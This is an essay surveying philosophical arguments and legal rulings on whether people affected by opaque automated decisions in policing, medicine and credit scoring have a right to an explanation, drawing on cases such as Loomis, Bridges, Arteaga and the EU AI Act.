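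One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm, who had bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they could not tell from a score alone that anything was wrong. Vredenburgh argues that they need to know why the employer considers the test relevant.

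Vredenburgh asks for the general rule, the main reasons for it, and what people can usually do to get a better result, along with free expert help in using this information. This is much less than an audit of logic. The Australian government, for example, looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The calculation would assign her $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she had no income and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

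That example is about errors, but the ability to plan matters even when the system makes none. Prisoners can decide to take a training course to improve their chance of parole only if they know that it counts, and they can't learn this from an accurate but unexplained prediction. The argument is weaker where people could not have changed the outcome. Nobody can plan their life around a sepsis model, and nothing Angela Lipps did in Tennessee could have prevented the face match in Fargo. She needed a way to contest the match, and an audit trail was more useful for that than the network's logic.

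Vredenburgh accepts that there may be no simple rule that exactly describes a complex model. She would allow institutions to give a more abstract explanation when they distribute benefits, but would rule out opaque procedures that impose serious harms and leave people unable to understand how to comply. A simplified rule could mislead them, since a prisoner might follow it faithfully and still be refused parole.

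### Due consideration

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl base the complaint on how the decision-maker treated the person. They argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have duties of consideration towards those affected, and that relying on an opaque system can violate these duties. The duties are partly about evidence and partly about how to act on it.

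A teacher who marks essays by their length could get many of the marks right, since longer essays may well be better. But a pupil who deserved a B and received one could still object that the teacher had not read the essay. Similarly, a parole board that follows a score without knowing whether it reflects a prisoner's conduct or home address may not have considered the case properly, even if the score is accurate.

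Unlike the 2 per cent complaint, this one does not depend on a mistake, but it is less clear that explaining the score would answer it. An opaque system might take more of the prisoner's file into account than a tired board does, and the board could hear the prisoner and weigh facts that the score leaves out. This would satisfy part of the duty even if no one understood the network. But if the board always follows the score, the hearing cannot change the decision.

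Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving people adequate reasons for government decisions is part of respecting their agency. They also worry that if government agencies rely on inscrutable predictions for long enough, people will be able to explain less and less of public life. This worry is hard to test because no single decision would cause the change.

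### Public reason

Public reason is the idea that those who exercise political power must justify it in terms that the people subject to it can accept. In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure used it to argue that organisations should be legally required to be able to explain automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure also answered the double standard argument, arguing that a single judge or doctor may be opaque, but courts and health systems have appeals and reviews that make up for gaps in one person's reasoning.

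Da Silva rejects Maclure's conclusion for medicine in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Before a hospital uses a device, the device may have to pass clinical trials, a regulator's safety review and an assessment of whether public money should pay for it. These checks produce reasons for using the device that outsiders can examine, even if nobody can explain how it computes its results. If public reason required knowledge of the mechanism, it would also rule out lithium, whose mechanism isn't fully understood. Test results can justify a tool if public reason only requires good reasons for permitting it.

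Da Silva imagines a tool that performs well on many different populations but whose SHAP attributions look bizarre, and would keep it in use while researchers investigated. This defence covers "at least lower risk" tools and depends on a high standard of evidence before approval and regular independent audits afterwards.

This reply is strong when the question is whether to allow a treatment, but weaker when a model rations care. Da Silva argues that opaque tools can meet a common standard for rationing, under which the reasons must be public and relevant and patients must be able to appeal. But a patient who loses an intensive care bed to somebody with a higher score may want to appeal her own ranking as well as the policy of using the model. She would need to know at least which facts about her the model used and whether correcting one of them would change the result.

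In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) treats legitimacy as whether people accept that those with power over them use it rightfully, which accuracy does not guarantee. Where nobody can explain single decisions, Abiri suggests that institutions publish the system's general principles, send short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and offer a second look. These measures could make people more willing to accept decisions, but a letter can be persuasive without being true, so its reasons would need checking, as post-hoc explanations do.

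### What a patient needs to know

Holm's argument that doctors need explanations also applies to accurate systems. He uses the example of the double mastectomy, which comes from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, to argue that evidence-based medicine involves more than good evidence. A doctor also has to interpret the evidence for a particular patient and consider what she values. One woman may reject a treatment because it would prevent her from doing something central to her life, and no prediction can determine how much that should count.

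Suppose the system predicts that the cancer will return in 3 per cent of similar patients after a double mastectomy and in 5 per cent after a less drastic operation. If these figures are well tested, a patient does not need to know how the network produced them to decide whether a difference of two percentage points is worth losing both breasts. A bare recommendation would be much less useful, because ranking the mastectomy first already depends on somebody's view of how much those two points are worth. Part of what is missing in the example is therefore a forecast for each option, rather than an explanation.

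She could still learn things from the system's reasons that she could not learn from its forecasts. If the system recommends surgery because of an inherited mutation, she may want her sisters to be tested for it. If it relied on a scan that she knows was blurred, she can ask for another. Doctors can often establish such facts without explaining the network. Holm's argument is most convincing when they cannot, and the system's recommendation is the only basis for choosing the more drastic treatment.

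### The case against a right to explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people generally have no such right. They argue that a right to explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions, explanations that public reason might demand, or explanations of a whole automated system would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to achieve its purpose. For example, if an outcome audit has shown that a lender treats groups fairly, explaining each refusal may add little protection against discrimination. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly doubts that automated systems can provide the kind of reasons people want.

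Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Whether these cases are rare is partly an empirical question, and nobody has a reliable answer for policing because so many police errors stay hidden. Even a right that people seldom need can be worth having if it protects them from something serious without imposing too great a burden.

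Another reply is that proven reliability is itself a reason. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that a system found more cancers than doctors did in a trial of women like her. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers and finds no consensus on whether doctors must also be able to explain the system's output. One objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient counted in the decision. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare the patient with the people in a black box's training data, much as with the participants in a drug trial. They find the case against black boxes that act alone more compelling, and complain that many authors confuse these with tools that only advise a doctor.

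Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a patient whose doctor suggests exploratory surgery on the advice of an accurate black box. They argue that tests can in principle settle worries about safety and fairness. Tests alone cannot settle whether the patient has given informed consent or whether anyone is accountable, though philosophers disagree about whether these require transparency. Lim and colleagues instead defend transparency on the grounds that doctors can learn from it. A doctor who sees that the system took a patient's ethnicity into account might investigate and find a genetic risk she had overlooked. They do not think this benefit always outweighs greater accuracy. Because the benefit is to patients' health, it supports transparency without establishing a separate right to reasons.

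### Consent and coercion

A reliability record is useful to a patient partly because she can act on it by getting a second opinion, choosing another treatment or refusing altogether. Her doctor is also supposed to act in her interest, and her consent helps to justify the treatment. Police arrest a suspect for the sake of other people, and she cannot refuse. Since they don't have her consent, they need a justification that she can challenge.

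In 1979 the legal scholar Charles Nesson described a case that tests whether accuracy could be enough for coercion. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard. Twenty-four of them kill a guard while the other hides, and no witness can say who hid. If the state prosecuted one of them at random, it would have the right person with a probability of

24 / 25 = 96 per cent.

Many people think a conviction would still be wrong, because the evidence includes nothing about what that prisoner did. Courts do convict people on DNA evidence, which also relies on statistics, but a DNA match links a trace from the crime to a particular person, and the defence can have the sample retested. A face match makes a similar link, though it is usually much weaker evidence. A risk score is closer to the prison yard case, since it reflects how often people with similar records reoffend.

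Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, argue that defendants and judges must be able to understand the logic of any AI system used in criminal justice. They compare an opaque system to a witness whom the defendant cannot cross-examine. They also want independent tests, regular audits in each place that uses a system, and numerical probabilities instead of labels such as "high risk", because people tend to overestimate the risk these labels imply. Numerical probabilities would help a judge even if the model remained opaque, whereas a printout of a face recognition network would give the defendant little to argue with.

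Simple decisions may not need a full explanation of the system's logic. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light, for whom a short description of what happened is enough. The driver can watch the film and dispute it, regardless of which software read the number plate.

The difference between consent and coercion justifies different standards, but it does not match the division between healthcare and policing. An unconscious patient cannot consent, and a hospital that detains a psychiatric patient uses coercion. When police use face recognition to identify a missing child, they may not be coercing anyone. The demand for reasons should be strictest when people cannot refuse a decision that others make against their interests, such as an arrest or a prison sentence.

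### Loomis and the secret risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool with a secret formula, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

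Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score when its calculation was a trade secret. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. They reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how often police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. Judges could consider COMPAS scores, but not as the deciding factor, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence. Future reports also had to warn judges that

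- the company kept the weights secret,
- nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin,
- some studies suggested that it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk, and
- such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

The court therefore required only a warning that the logic and local test results were missing, together with the judge's own reasons. Loomis could have found a wrong number of arrests in his report, but not how much the error had raised his score. Rerunning the calculation with the correct number would have shown that. The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, which would make them unnecessary. If they did affect the sentence, Loomis had no way to challenge the calculation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017).

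### Bridges and the duty to ask about bias

Between 2017 and 2019, South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on any watchlist, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff. He challenged the police in court and lost, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*).

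The judges found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's assessment of the effects on data protection was inadequate. The force had also breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept that using the cameras was disproportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor.

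The court said there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police had still acted unlawfully by failing to ask whether it was. The ruling would therefore apply even if a later test showed the software was fair. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, reports the court's view that good processes tend to produce better decisions and help make authorities accountable whatever the outcome. Goulding (2021) notes in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a set of slides from the campaign group that supported Bridges, that the force had no access to the manufacturer's information and had done no proper testing. The court did not accept commercial secrecy as an excuse. Its ruling requires clear rules for using the cameras and a serious effort to obtain test results, but not an explanation of how the network compares faces.

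### Self-learning systems at the border

The EU's Court of Justice has come closer to requiring open logic. EU law lets governments screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime, using criteria set in advance. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version. In June 2022 the court allowed the screening to continue within strict limits, but ruled that governments may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

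The court's first reason was that criteria a system can rewrite for itself are not set in advance. Its second was that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. The first reason would not clearly exclude a network whose weights engineers have fixed, but the second could.

In 2018 and 2019, individual review cleared at least five of every six passengers whom the automated system had flagged. The judges' point about remedies would hold even if the system were accurate, because a passenger could still be unable to argue against a match. The court required individual human review and records of the processing. It also held that a judge, and normally the passenger, must be able to examine the grounds for a decision, the criteria and how the program applied them.

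### What the defence may see

In 2019, New Jersey police investigating an armed robbery sent surveillance footage to the New York police, who ran a face recognition search and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked out his photograph. His lawyers asked for details of the search, and the trial judge refused. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), an appeals court reversed that decision.

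The court ordered prosecutors to disclose information including the software's source code and error rates, the original picture and any edited versions, the other candidates the search had returned, and the examiner's qualifications. It reasoned that the technology was new and that the defence needed this material to test the software's reliability and question how police came to suspect Arteaga. If the software had returned another plausible candidate, for example, his lawyers could ask why detectives had not investigated that person.

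This order covers logic, test results and records. The source code is probably the least useful of these for a neural network, because matches depend mostly on the learned weights. The edited picture and the list of candidates could help a lawyer who knows no computer science.

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose using error rates to decide when to override these objections. An organisation would first disclose how its errors are distributed across groups and outcomes, which reveals no secrets. Large differences between groups, or many more errors of one kind than another, would create a presumption that it must disclose more. Different people could receive different information, so a court might see details that a competitor would not.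 An outcome audit would then be the first step towards examining the logic. However, a defendant whose case was a rare error in a system that is accurate on average would still need an order like Arteaga's.

### An explanation that a customer can use

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* notes that lawyers disagree about what this phrase means. The Court of Justice clarified it in February 2025, in a case about the credit rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it.

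The court ruled that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might satisfy the law by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If it claims some of this information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

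The judgment requires an account of the logic, but not disclosure of every weight. Even with an opaque model, an organisation could provide much of this account by changing one entry and rerunning the model. The requirement is therefore close to what Vredenburgh wants, although it gives a customer more information about the particular decision. Gillis and Simons had argued in *Explanation < Justification* that the debate over the GDPR should focus on whether organisations can justify their decisions. A customer may learn that a different address would have earned a better score and still have no reason to think that addresses should count.

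The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, though the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right would usually not cover a treatment chosen by a doctor who had properly considered a system's advice. A separate EU directive governs how police handle personal data in criminal investigations.

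### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on records, test results and explanations. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and police tools. These systems must record events automatically, and organisations that use them must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and overrule it.

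The rules for remote face recognition are more specific. The logs must identify the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Fargo's detectives would have seen their mistake in such a log. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

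Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision that seriously affects them, and for the main elements of the decision. This right covers many high-risk uses in policing, as well as emergency triage of patients. It does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, such as a typical program for reading mammograms. The Act therefore gives a suspect a stronger claim to an explanation than most patients have, which fits policing's reliance on coercion and medicine's on consent. But an explanation of the system's role may reveal little about why a network produced a particular score.

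Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime. It still allows tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, a condition that resembles the American rule on police stops.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most duties on high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

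### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts require expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. A committee of the federal judiciary has proposed a new Rule of Evidence, 707, that would hold such output to the same standard as an expert's testimony. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. A new rule needs the Supreme Court's approval, after which Congress has at least seven months to block it.

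Rule 707 would mainly call for test results and evidence that the system worked properly in the particular case, much as PCAST recommended for fingerprints. It would not expressly require anyone to explain a network's logic, though a judge might find it hard to assess a method's reliability without some explanation of how it works.

It would not have protected Angela Lipps or Eric Loomis, even in a federal court, because most of the federal rules of evidence do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or sentences a defendant. Many criminal cases also end in a guilty plea before any trial. Defendants in these cases depend on the disclosure that courts order earlier, as in *Arteaga*, and on judges who ask what evidence supports a warrant application besides the machine's output.
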